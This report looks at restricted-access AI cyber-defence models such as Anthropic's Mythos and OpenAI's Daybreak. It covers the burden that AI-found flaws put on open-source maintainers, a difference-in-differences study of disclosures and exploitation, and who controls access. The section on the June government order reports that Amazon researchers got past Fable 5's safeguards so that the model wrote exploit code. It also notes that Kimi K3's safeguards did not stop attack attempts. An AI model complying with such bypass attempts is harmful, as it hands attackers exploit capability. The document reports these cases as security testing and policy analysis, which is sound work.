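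The larger sum, Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source developers, is less useful than it looks. The fund, announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A maintainer can use credits to check a report or draft a patch, but not to replace the pay lost by taking a day off work. The fund also pays for OSS Scanner's free scans, so part of it produces more reports. Cash for maintainers' time would help a project like Lintel more.

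A provider can also send a suggested patch with each report, as Anthropic does where it can. At cURL a few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Stenberg still asks reporters for patches, because one that gets 80% of the way helps the team understand the problem. He also wants a short explanation in the reporter's own words and a test that triggers the flaw, which maintainers can keep to check that the flaw never returns. The backwards report shows why nobody should apply a model's patch automatically.

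Sending fewer findings at a time gives maintainers time to fix them. Some asked Anthropic in May to slow down, and Anthropic now promises in its policy to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. But others can find the same flaws while a company holds them back. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, have several times seen another researcher independently find a flaw that AI had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. So it makes sense to hold back minor findings and send serious ones immediately.

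Anthropic, however, is about to shorten its disclosure deadlines from 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish details after 30 days if they are high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. An engaged maintainer can ask for 14 more days. Suppose Lintel's volunteers have ten hours a week between them and receive 45 confirmed reports that each take three hours to check. Checking alone would take about 95 days. Shorter deadlines are reasonable for flaws that attackers may soon find, but they need to come with help for projects that can't meet them.

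cURL has reduced its own burden by working in public. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its open tracker, where anyone can help to assess and repair them. Attackers can read the tracker too, and Stenberg accepts that they get a slightly longer chance to use these flaws. He wrote that the maintainers were overloaded and that "we aim to not drown".

The fourth remedy is for projects to share a team that checks reports. Anthropic has a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports. Valiño told members in *Strategic Security Update* that the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, had received access to Mythos Preview through Alpha-Omega and would notify its projects of flaws. One team can reproduce flaws and remove duplicates for dozens of small projects that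 could never hire a security specialist. The team will know each program less well than its maintainer does, so the maintainer still has to judge severity and approve the repair.

Pooled checking is probably the best option for small projects because it removes bad reports before a volunteer sees them. It works best if the foundation can also pay someone to write the patches. A well-staffed project like OpenSSL may prefer raw results as soon as the model produces them.

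### Signs that the pipeline is failing

A group that shares a model can watch for these signs before its maintainers start to leave:

- The number of unreviewed findings rises for several months in a row. The group should then scan less, or review only findings that look serious.
- Maintainers answer reports but don't release patches. On Anthropic's dashboard they had answered 3,635 reports, nearly six times the number patched, which suggests that many had read the reports but lacked the time or the will to act on them.
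- Maintainers keep lowering the model's severity ratings. Someone should correct the instructions the model uses for that project before it sends another batch.
- Duplicates come to light only after the reports have gone out.
- The provider announces how many flaws it found but not the typical time from report to patch, or it publishes two different counts of repairs without reconciling them.
- Distributors and large users take weeks to pass on a patch that is already public. More scanning would only add to their queue.

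## Measuring whether early access helped defenders

A restricted access programme helps defenders if attackers break into fewer systems than they would have without it. Nobody can count the break-ins that a programme prevented, so providers and researchers instead count the flaws that members find, disclose and repair, and the flaws that attackers exploit.

Most of these counts can rise while security stays the same. If a model finds 20 flaws in Lintel, the fictional file-unpacking program, the count of flaws found rises by 20 that day, but a bank that uses Lintel is no safer until it installs the patches. The number of flaws exploited is closest to what matters, though it includes only those used in attacks that somebody detected and reported.

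The most detailed evidence on Project Glasswing's effects comes from the November 2026 study by Mosk, who compared companies that had Mythos Preview with companies that could not get it.

### How the comparison works

Counting members' flaws before and after the launch would not be enough, because AI tools were improving everywhere. Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The numbers in this example are invented:

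| Flaws disclosed per firm per month | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the model | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Firms without it | 4 | 6 | 1.5 times |

The method uses the second group's growth to estimate the effect of everything else that changed, such as better public AI models. If disclosures by the firms with the model had also grown by a factor of 1.5, those firms would have disclosed 30 flaws a month. They disclosed 60. By this estimate, access doubled their disclosures, adding 30 a month.

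That conclusion assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model, which nobody can test directly. If the first group had already been about to hire a hundred security engineers, the method would count their work as an effect of the model.

Mosk's main equation does the same calculation for many firms and months at once:

log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access + error

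N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. Access is 1 from the month the firm got the model and 0 otherwise. Taking logarithms turns growth rates into differences, and adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when N is 0. A coefficient of β means access multiplied disclosures by about e^β.

### The firms

The group with access consists of 13 firms: the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded throughout. Mosk followed both groups from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. He counted flaws in the CVE catalogue and added those that appeared only in China's national database.

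The Chinese firms make some of the same kinds of products, including phones, operating systems and network equipment, but they are much smaller. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm averaged 29 disclosed flaws a month, while a Chinese firm averaged 0.6. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for over 40% of the Chinese flaws in the main period, so the study partly compares Microsoft and Google with makers of home routers.

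Mosk therefore used a second comparison group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. He ended that comparison in May because any of these firms might have been among the roughly 150 organisations that joined in June.

Some of the 26 evidently had access before then. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs through Glasswing, and Reuters reported in April that four of the five banks had the model. These firms publish few flaws or none, so counting them as outsiders probably makes little difference to the result. But the April launch included more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, and others in the comparison group could have been among them. If access raised their disclosures too, this comparison understates the effect.

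### More disclosures, by a margin that depends on the comparison

Mosk estimated β at 0.784, meaning access more than doubled disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm per month. The increase included high-impact flaws, those with an above-median score for the damage they allow. Disclosures of these rose by about 150%, or roughly 23 per firm per month. Disclosures of flaws that a remote attacker can exploit without a password or a victim's help about doubled.

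AI models find memory errors like Lintel's most easily, because a crash confirms them. But the number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file, also doubled.

Mosk varied the comparison in several ways. Converted to percentages, his estimates are:

| Comparison | Estimated effect of access on disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms (main result) | +119% |
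| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | about +90% |
| Main comparison without Anthropic | +137% |
| Allowing Glasswing firms their own growth trend since January 2024 | +99% |
| Separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 | +63% |
| The 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| A pretend launch in April 2025 | −3%, indistinguishable from zero |

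The pretend launch in the last row showed no effect. If Glasswing firms had already been pulling away from Chinese ones, it probably would have shown one. The two groups also showed no clear divergence in the months before the launch partners got early access in March 2026. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms changes the main result only modestly, and adding Russian firms doesn't change it, since nine of them contributed just ten flaws.

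The 40% figure covers only the first two months after the launch, and it is only weakly significant under Mosk's usual test. The estimated effect against the Chinese firms was also small in those months, at about 27% and 68%, so the 40% figure challenges the main result less than it seems to. The effect against the Chinese firms grew from June onwards, when Mosk no longer had a large non-Chinese group he could treat as outsiders. The claim that disclosures more than doubled therefore depends heavily on Chinese firms being a fair comparison.

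Oracle was not a launch partner, but its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September. It may have joined Glasswing in June or used other tools. Either way, the increase extended beyond the original members.

Chinese disclosure rules could also have distorted the comparison. If the authorities had started suppressing reports of flaws after April, Glasswing firms would have looked better only because Chinese firms looked worse. Mosk found no sign of this. Flaws that Chinese makers catalogued themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the number of independent researchers credited with finding flaws in Chinese products rose from 50 to 57. He could not check for flaws that never reached a public database.

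### Was it the model?

The estimate includes any advantage Glasswing firms got from other American models that Chinese firms could not use. When Mosk tries to separate out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls by roughly half. He can't separate the two cleanly because he had only February and March to measure Opus 4.6 alone, and the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

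Company security teams give more direct evidence. Before getting access, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, and afterwards it published 32. That fits Anthropic's report in May that several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. The median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it also fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply releasing a stock of old findings.

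But internal teams account for only about a third of the rise in disclosures, or two fifths if Mosk includes flaws that makers listed without crediting anyone. Outsiders account for another two fifths, as their reports rose from 18 to 54 per firm per month. Some outsiders may have had access to Mythos Preview, because a Google engineer who finds a flaw in a Microsoft product counts as an outsider. The others had to use public models or their own skill, so early access cannot directly explain their findings.

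Money is another possible explanation, as the research group Epoch AI argued in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic gave members usage credits along with the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. cURL's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners when they received the results of a Mythos Preview scan, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

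Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real, which reduces the work of checking reports. The model may therefore have helped members most by giving them fewer false reports to read. Mosk's study measures the combined effect of the model and the credits, so it cannot show how much a provider would achieve by paying for searches with a public model.

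### Repairs did not slow, among the flaws that became public

A surge of findings could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk looked for this in 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records the date. Glasswing firms became no slower than other makers at fixing these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But even before access, they had fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days.

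The Linux distributors that pass patches on to users also kept up, still taking a median of one day to ship a fix for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software.

These results are reassuring, but there is a large gap in the data. The Zero Day Initiative publishes a flaw once the maker has fixed it, so reports still in a maker's queue are missing. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mosk accepts that the makers' capacity to fix flaws may be limiting disclosures. His study also has no data on when users installed the patches.

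### Fewer flaws exploited as a share, but not in number

More disclosures could have helped attackers, who read the same notices as defenders. To check this, Mosk used two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security company VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms.

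The number of exploited flaws did not detectably change. The share exploited can fall even so, because it is the number exploited divided by the number disclosed. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 342 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. If disclosures rise by two thirds to 570 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1%.

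The falling share suggests that attackers mostly ignored the additional flaws, at least for the first few months, but it does not show that Glasswing prevented attacks. Public exploit code for the firms' flaws grew roughly in line with disclosures, so attackers had more ready-made methods available but apparently did not use more of them.

Even the fall in the share is uncertain. Compared with Chinese firms, it is statistically significant for exploitation within one month but not within three. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, it is significant within three months but not within one. The first evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears much later, a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for Glasswing firms. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

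The result on the number of exploited flaws comes only from the comparison with non-Chinese firms, so it covers only flaws published in April and May. The data rule out a doubling, but not a smaller rise or fall.

If defenders were finding flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days would eventually fall, but it has not fallen yet. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication did fall by about 70%, but some of that drop would be expected even if attackers had just as many zero-days as before. Firms often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, while flaws that models find by reading code have usually not been exploited. Adding thousands of flaws found by models to the total therefore lowers the share.

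A real fall in zero-days would be hard to detect this soon. The 13 firms have about four a month, or 24 in half a year, so a drop to 18 could easily be due to chance. Attackers had also developed many of the exploits they used in 2026 before Glasswing began. Mosk can extend the study as more data arrive, and the number of zero-days in 2027 will be a much better test.

Evidence from the wider market is mixed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in that period, a number VulnCheck described as steady. But Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, reported that newly exploited flaws rose by as much as 40% in the second quarter. Neither company separated programme members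 from other firms, so a general increase in attacks would not show that Glasswing failed.

### Outside researchers moved to other companies' code

Once large companies could search their own code with Mythos Preview, independent researchers without it were less likely to be the first to report a flaw and earn the reward. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had received credit for finding at least one flaw in 2024.

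Researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch, compared with researchers who had not worked on those products. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other non-Chinese companies. They were just as likely as before to be active in any month, so they seem to have changed targets rather than stopped looking. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have reached companies that never had access to the model.

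The drop is small, at about one flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' products, or roughly 40 a month in total. Newcomers more than made up for it, as the number of flaws in these firms' products found only by people with no credits in 2024 quadrupled. That is why outside reports to the firms tripled overall.

Some of the 57% may be unrelated to Mythos Preview, because the same researchers' reports to Glasswing firms were already gradually declining during 2025. Such a decline is common among people who stand out because of one busy year. Mosk also could not measure the researchers' income, and a researcher who finds as many flaws as before but receives smaller rewards may still leave in a year or two.

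### The larger totals

Anthropic's own figures are far higher than Mosk's. In October it published a survey of some Glasswing partners, who had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. People had so far rated about a quarter of the combined total, more than 33,000, as high or critical. Because only a limited number of partners supplied data, Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, CNA reported.

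Software makers and researchers worldwide published about 30,000 flaws of every severity in the CVE catalogue over the same four months, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). The surveyed partners therefore reported more than four times that many. Mosk's 13 firms disclosed only about 5,000.

Much of the gap probably consists of flaws in systems that only their owner uses. A company that repairs its own server usually has no reason to publish a notice, because nobody else needs to install the patch. Cloudflare had found its 2,000 bugs by May, but Mosk recorded no published flaws in its products for April and May. JPMorganChase has published no flaws since at least January 2024, so Mosk's method cannot detect any benefit the bank gained from Mythos Preview.

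The rest could be flaws that partners had not repaired yet, or had counted in different ways. One company might count a flaw that appears in ten programs as one flaw, and another might count it as ten. The suggestion that the true figure is five times higher is even weaker, because partners that found a lot may have been more willing to answer. Help Net Security also noted that the data came from a subset of partners. The survey is good evidence that members found a great many flaws, but the 129,000 figure doesn't measure how much safer anyone became.

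Epoch AI's (2026) counts of published flaws are easier to check. They cover high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large software makers and open-source projects. Before Mythos Preview, these organizations had published at most about 490 in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

Epoch AI's separate count covers everyone who publishes in the catalogue. The number of serious flaws rose from an average of about 1,630 a month in 2025 to 8,492 in October 2026, then fell to 7,995 in November. The count was lower in April, the month of the launch, than in March.

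These totals show a large rise, but they have no comparison group. The 21 organisations include several that were not launch partners, such as Oracle, Adobe and SAP. Epoch AI thinks that greater interest in looking for flaws explains part of the rise. The totals became even less informative about Glasswing's effect as more companies gained access to strong models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

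A fuller account from Anthropic could help settle some of this. The company said in its May report that it would give "much more detail" once patches were widely deployed. That condition has no date, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has been met. CNA's and Help Net Security's accounts of the October survey give the number and severity of the flaws found, but not how many the partners had repaired.

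### Why open-source repairs can lag behind

Mosk found that repair did not slow, but Anthropic's open-source ledger shows few repairs. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they mostly concern different people. Microsoft and Google have paid security teams and release patches on a schedule, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

The sources also leave out different things. Makers usually publish a flaw together with its patch, so Mosk's data mainly covers repaired flaws. Anthropic's ledger also includes flaws that haven't been repaired yet. If a member and a volunteer project each fixed 100 of 1,000 flaws, Mosk's data could show 100 prompt repairs for each, while a ledger would show 900 unrepaired flaws for each.

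The Linux Foundation, the main open-source organisation among the 13 firms, had no similar surge. Mosk attributes about 9 flaws a month to it before the launch, 13 in April and May, and between 9 and 10 from June to September. Over the same period, Google's count rose from 70 to 671.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all flaws catalogued in the year to early November. Attackers had exploited two of them. The count is fair evidence about Anthropic's own searches, mostly of open-source code, but poor evidence about Glasswing as a whole, because a flaw that Microsoft's staff find in Windows with Mythos Preview will normally be credited to Microsoft.

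### Figures a programme should publish

Providers and members already hold most of the data that would settle these doubts. A programme can publish the following totals without naming members or revealing any unrepaired flaw:

- How many members had access in each month, and how many of them supplied data.
- Confirmed flaws after removing duplicates, with separate totals for systems that only the member runs and products that other people install.
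- The median time from report to patch, and how many flaws are still open after 30, 90 and 180 days. Without the open ones, a programme can look fast by finishing only the easy repairs.
- The share of installations that have the patch a week and a month after its release. Makers of phones and browsers that update themselves can measure this, though a project like Lintel usually cannot.
- The number of flaws in members' products that attackers exploited, before and after publication. The share alone falls whenever members disclose more.
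- How often somebody else found the same flaw before the patch came out. If outsiders independently found 10 of every 100, attackers could probably have found some of them too, and early repair was worth a lot. If they found none, the search may have prevented very little.
- The cost of each repaired flaw in credits and staff time, along with the results of running a public model on a sample of the same code with the same budget. This would show how much the restricted model adds.

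Bias from how members were chosen is harder to correct afterwards, because large companies with good security teams differ from everyone else in many ways. A provider with more qualified applicants than places could draw lots to decide who starts first. If 100 similar hospitals and software companies qualify and 50 start three months early, the other 50 are a much fairer comparison than Chinese router makers. Applicants in urgent need could skip the draw if the provider leaves them out of the comparison.

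## Limiting the power of whoever controls access

The better a restricted model works, the more power its provider has over the organisations that want it. Four things can go wrong. The provider may be unfair in choosing whom to protect. Members may use the model to get ahead of their competitors. Defenders may come to depend on one supplier. A government may switch the model off or direct how people use it.

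A remedy for one of these problems may not solve another. An appeals process would help a researcher whom OpenAI rejected by mistake, but it would not have helped anyone on 12 June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

### The provider chooses whom to protect

The terms of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let the company narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. Requiring a violation protects customers less than it seems to, because Anthropic also decides whether one has happened.

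A thief with a hospital's login can do damage within minutes, so Anthropic has to be able to cut off an account before it hears the hospital's side. The weakness is that the terms mention no appeal afterwards. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, which helps if a document was missing but not if the reviewer misunderstood the applicant's work. The terms don't specify whether a customer removed for a violation can also reapply.

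OpenAI presented its security scheme as fairer than Glasswing. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser to technology companies, quotes OpenAI's aim of avoiding "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". But automated checks can also produce decisions that nobody will explain. In August 2026, OpenAI removed some individual users' access to Daybreak Blue, its defensive tier. On a help page updated around 20 August, OpenAI blamed a technical issue in its verification process and apologised for "our error". Those users could apply again, but OpenAI did not promise to restore their access. According to the same page, verification allowed no retries or appeals, and support staff could not change or explain a result.

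One user reported on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that they lost access after being approved for more than a month. They verified again as instructed and were then found ineligible. Support staff confirmed the technical issue but could not restore the earlier approval.

OpenAI doesn't say on its page what the issue was, how many people it affected or where they lived. The wording suggests that the system approved accounts it should have rejected. If so, OpenAI had a reason to remove them, but users who had done nothing wrong still deserved to know which requirement they failed. Location may have been the problem for some, since OpenAI now says that Daybreak isn't available in every region, though it doesn't list the regions. It has also relaxed the rule on retries, so users can try again if the verification system offers another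 attempt, but support staff still can't overrule the result.

### Members get ahead of their competitors

Security companies have more to gain from early access than banks do, because finding flaws is what they sell. Some banks complained in April that JPMorganChase had an unfair advantage, and access does seem to have helped members find more flaws. But few customers choose a bank by how quickly it patches its servers, and rival banks benefit when someone repairs software they all use.

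Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, and also decides whether competing products can use the restricted models. A security company needs separate approval for each product or service it builds on those models. Anthropic accepts applications for services run by the security company's own staff and for defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model instructions.

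These limits have a clear security purpose, and Claude Security's customers can't instruct Mythos 5 directly either. There is no evidence that Anthropic has favoured its own product, but a company that it turns down has no way to check.

### Defenders depend on one supplier

A supplier can disrupt its customers' work just by replacing a model. In June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine large British banks. OpenAI says the version that customers connect to their own software will stop working on 1 February 2027, about eight months after that offer. It advises customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, which for organisations in Daybreak Red means at least GPT-5.6 Cyber. But OpenAI explained in August that access to the old model did not automatically include Daybreak Red. A bank not approved for Daybreak Red has to apply or go back to a general model.

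OpenAI gave notice, and software companies routinely retire old products, but the bank still has to test the replacement. The new model may miss flaws that the old one found or refuse requests that the old one accepted.

Mistral, a French AI company, started work on its own model in response to European banks being unable to get Mythos Preview. This would give those banks a supplier that an order to Anthropic could not cut off. But training a leading model is expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such models.

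To serve banks, Mistral mainly needs a model that reads code well, not one that matches the best American models at everything. It also faces competition from OpenAI, which began offering its cyber model in Europe in May (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted*). That gave European banks a possible supplier besides Anthropic, but both companies are subject to the US government.

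### A government switches the tool off

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) pointed out that this included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

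The government used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got the model to identify software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several older versions of Claude, and all eight could do it.

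Amazon is both a Glasswing partner and a competitor of Anthropic. Nothing suggests that it acted for commercial reasons, and a good partner should look for weak safeguards. But Amazon's finding led to every other member losing the tool, and there was no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). These were a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic announced on 1 July, 19 days after the order, that it had restored access. On 30 June, however, Anthropic was still working with officials on access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners,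 American and foreign.

Before the order ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary users. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the testers were right about the old safeguards, the government had little reason to keep the models switched off for over two weeks. But most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the finding look minor.

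The order probably did defenders little lasting harm. Mythos 5 was three days old, and Anthropic's other models kept working, presumably including Mythos Preview. The same order in December would do more damage, because Anthropic has since opened its newer models to many more security teams.

The next order might also be easier to issue. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would let a provider obey the order without cutting off Americans. A British hospital would then lose its tool, while American companies, which have more influence in Washington, would have less reason to complain.

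### A government directs its use

In the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved. Wingrove and Metz reported that it did so at the administration's request. The administration had not ordered the limit, but OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor.

Anthropic wanted extra limits on what the armed forces could do with its models, and after contract talks failed, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. The National Security Agency, part of that department, has still used Mythos. Intelligence agencies protect some systems and break into others, so an agency that learns of an unpatched flaw may want to keep it secret and use it.

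When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to powerful new models, computing power for testing, and its reports on attackers before publication. It also promised to take part in a new government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether an agency could delay a warning to the maker of the affected software. A foreign company deciding whether to join should ask about this, just as an American company would ask about China's reporting law.

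### Who should control access?

A provider knows its model best and can act fastest. When it sees an unusual pattern of requests, it can suspend the account and change a filter without waiting for a committee. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and even some officials whose banks were left out approved of its caution, including Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank.

The provider has a conflict of interest because it makes money from access and competes with some of the applicants. Competition between providers offers some protection, since a bank that Anthropic refuses can try OpenAI. But it rewards the provider that vets applicants less strictly, and it doesn't help an applicant that both refuse.

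Supporters of government control can point out that a failed safeguard endangers people who never bought the product. A government can apply one rule to every provider, may have secret intelligence about attackers, and answers to voters. Even Anthropic, while objecting to the June order, wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

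The US government issued the June order without such a process while it was in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about security or politics. A law could require written reasons, technical evidence and a quick hearing, closed to the public if the evidence is secret. These requirements would make abuse harder within the United States, but a hospital in Spain would still depend on US officials, whom Spanish voters cannot remove. Its access could also depend on the European Commission, which, as Riegler and colleagues note, has had the power since August to restrict a model's availability in the EU.

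An independent body could keep the decision away from both competitors and politicians. Anthropic suggested this at Glasswing's launch, writing that an "independent, third-party body" bringing together companies and the public sector might be the ideal home for such work "in the medium term". No such body appears to exist yet. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into another programme that it runs.

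*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* lists four things an industry oversight body would need: independent expert assessors, a serious disadvantage for companies that stay outside, participation by the whole industry, and a regulator, insurer or court that gives its judgments force. The paper's author helped design the board that can overrule Meta's decisions on content. Other industries have similar bodies. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, every American nuclear utility joined a common safety institute. In online advertising, companies publicly promise to follow a shared code, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that break the promise. The advertising industry's body has taken more than 120 compliance actions.

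The essay also warns that a badly designed body could become a cartel, with competitors having to seek licences from established companies. To prevent this, it proposes a separate board, separate funding and tests that companies know in advance. Antitrust law would limit what the members could decide together.

These precedents fit some parts of an access body's job better than others. The nuclear institute assesses power plants but does not choose which towns get electricity. An access body would have to decide whether a hospital or a software maker gets access first, and reject some honest applicants. It would also depend on the provider to run the model. If the provider were American, the US government could order it to stop, whatever the body had decided.

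The remaining option is for nobody to control access. With an open-weight model, a maintainer in any country can search code for flaws on their own machine without applying to anyone, and no company keeps a record of what they find. Nobody could have remotely switched off such a model on 12 June. But a criminal can use the model just as freely, and can also remove its safeguards.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, gives an idea of the trade-off. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment by British and American government testers:

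| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the target program, in 41 exploit tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Completed the whole network, in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

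Supporters of open models can reply that defenders may as well use Kimi K3 because attackers already have it. That is a good reason to use existing open models, but a much weaker one for publishing the weights of the strongest closed models. Publishing those would give every attacker the ability behind the 20 successes in the first row. Open-weight models are better as a backup to controlled access than as a replacement for it. Even as a backup, they carry political risks, because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models and a government could discourage or ban their use.

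The best arrangement would probably divide the power. The provider could suspend an account immediately, but someone outside its sales and product teams would have to confirm the suspension within a few days. A government could stop a whole model only under a law that required evidence and set an end date.

### Remedies and what they cost

Publishing the criteria for access is the easiest remedy. It saves unqualified applicants the effort of applying and makes favouritism easier to spot. Dishonest applicants will also read the criteria and collect the right certificates, so a provider may reasonably keep its fraud checks secret while publishing what honest applicants need to show.

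**Giving reasons for rejections and hearing appeals** takes staff time, though less than providers might fear. In an invented example, a provider rejects 2,000 of 10,000 applications, and a quarter of the rejected applicants appeal. At two hours per appeal, the provider needs 1,000 hours, a little over half of one person's working year. It would have to receive many more appeals before the workload became a serious objection. A larger risk is that an attacker could learn from detailed reasons how to pass next time. The provider can say "we could not confirm your testing accreditation" without revealing how it detects a forged one.

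**An outside auditor** could compare a sample of approvals and rejections to find applicants who submitted similar evidence but got different answers. The auditor would need good security because it would see confidential applications. If the provider chooses and pays the auditor, it may choose a lenient one. A regulator or an independent board could choose instead, with the provider still paying. The audit should also cover what large customers build around the model. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess an AI system's ability to attack should fall on whoever controls that system, who may not be the model's provider.

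Using several suppliers protects a bank less than it seems to if one government controls them all. Suppose each of two American providers has a 5% chance of a long interruption in a given year. If the interruptions are unrelated, a bank that uses both has a 0.25% chance of losing both in the same year. But if 3 of the 5 percentage points come from government action that would hit both companies, the chance of losing both is about 3%, or 12 times as high. A European or open-weight backup avoids that shared risk, but it may find fewer flaws, and the bank pays to test and maintain two systems.

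**Guaranteed continuity** would require a provider to keep a hospital or payment system connected during a dispute, or at least let it use an older model for 90 days. The provider would have to maintain old models and might have to keep serving a customer it no longer trusted, so the guarantee should exclude stolen accounts and deliberate misuse. No contract can override a lawful government order, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses in allied countries had no contractual remedy in June.

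Under **access agreements between allied states**, the United States could promise to consult Britain or Japan before cutting off their hospitals and banks, and to limit any suspension to the users or misuse it was worried about. In return, its allies would probably have to accept American rules on vetting and re-export. Countries outside the agreement might wait longer for access, and a future president could withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend combining such guarantees with open-weight backups, shared regional capacity and better basic security. Most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which defenders can fix without a frontier model.

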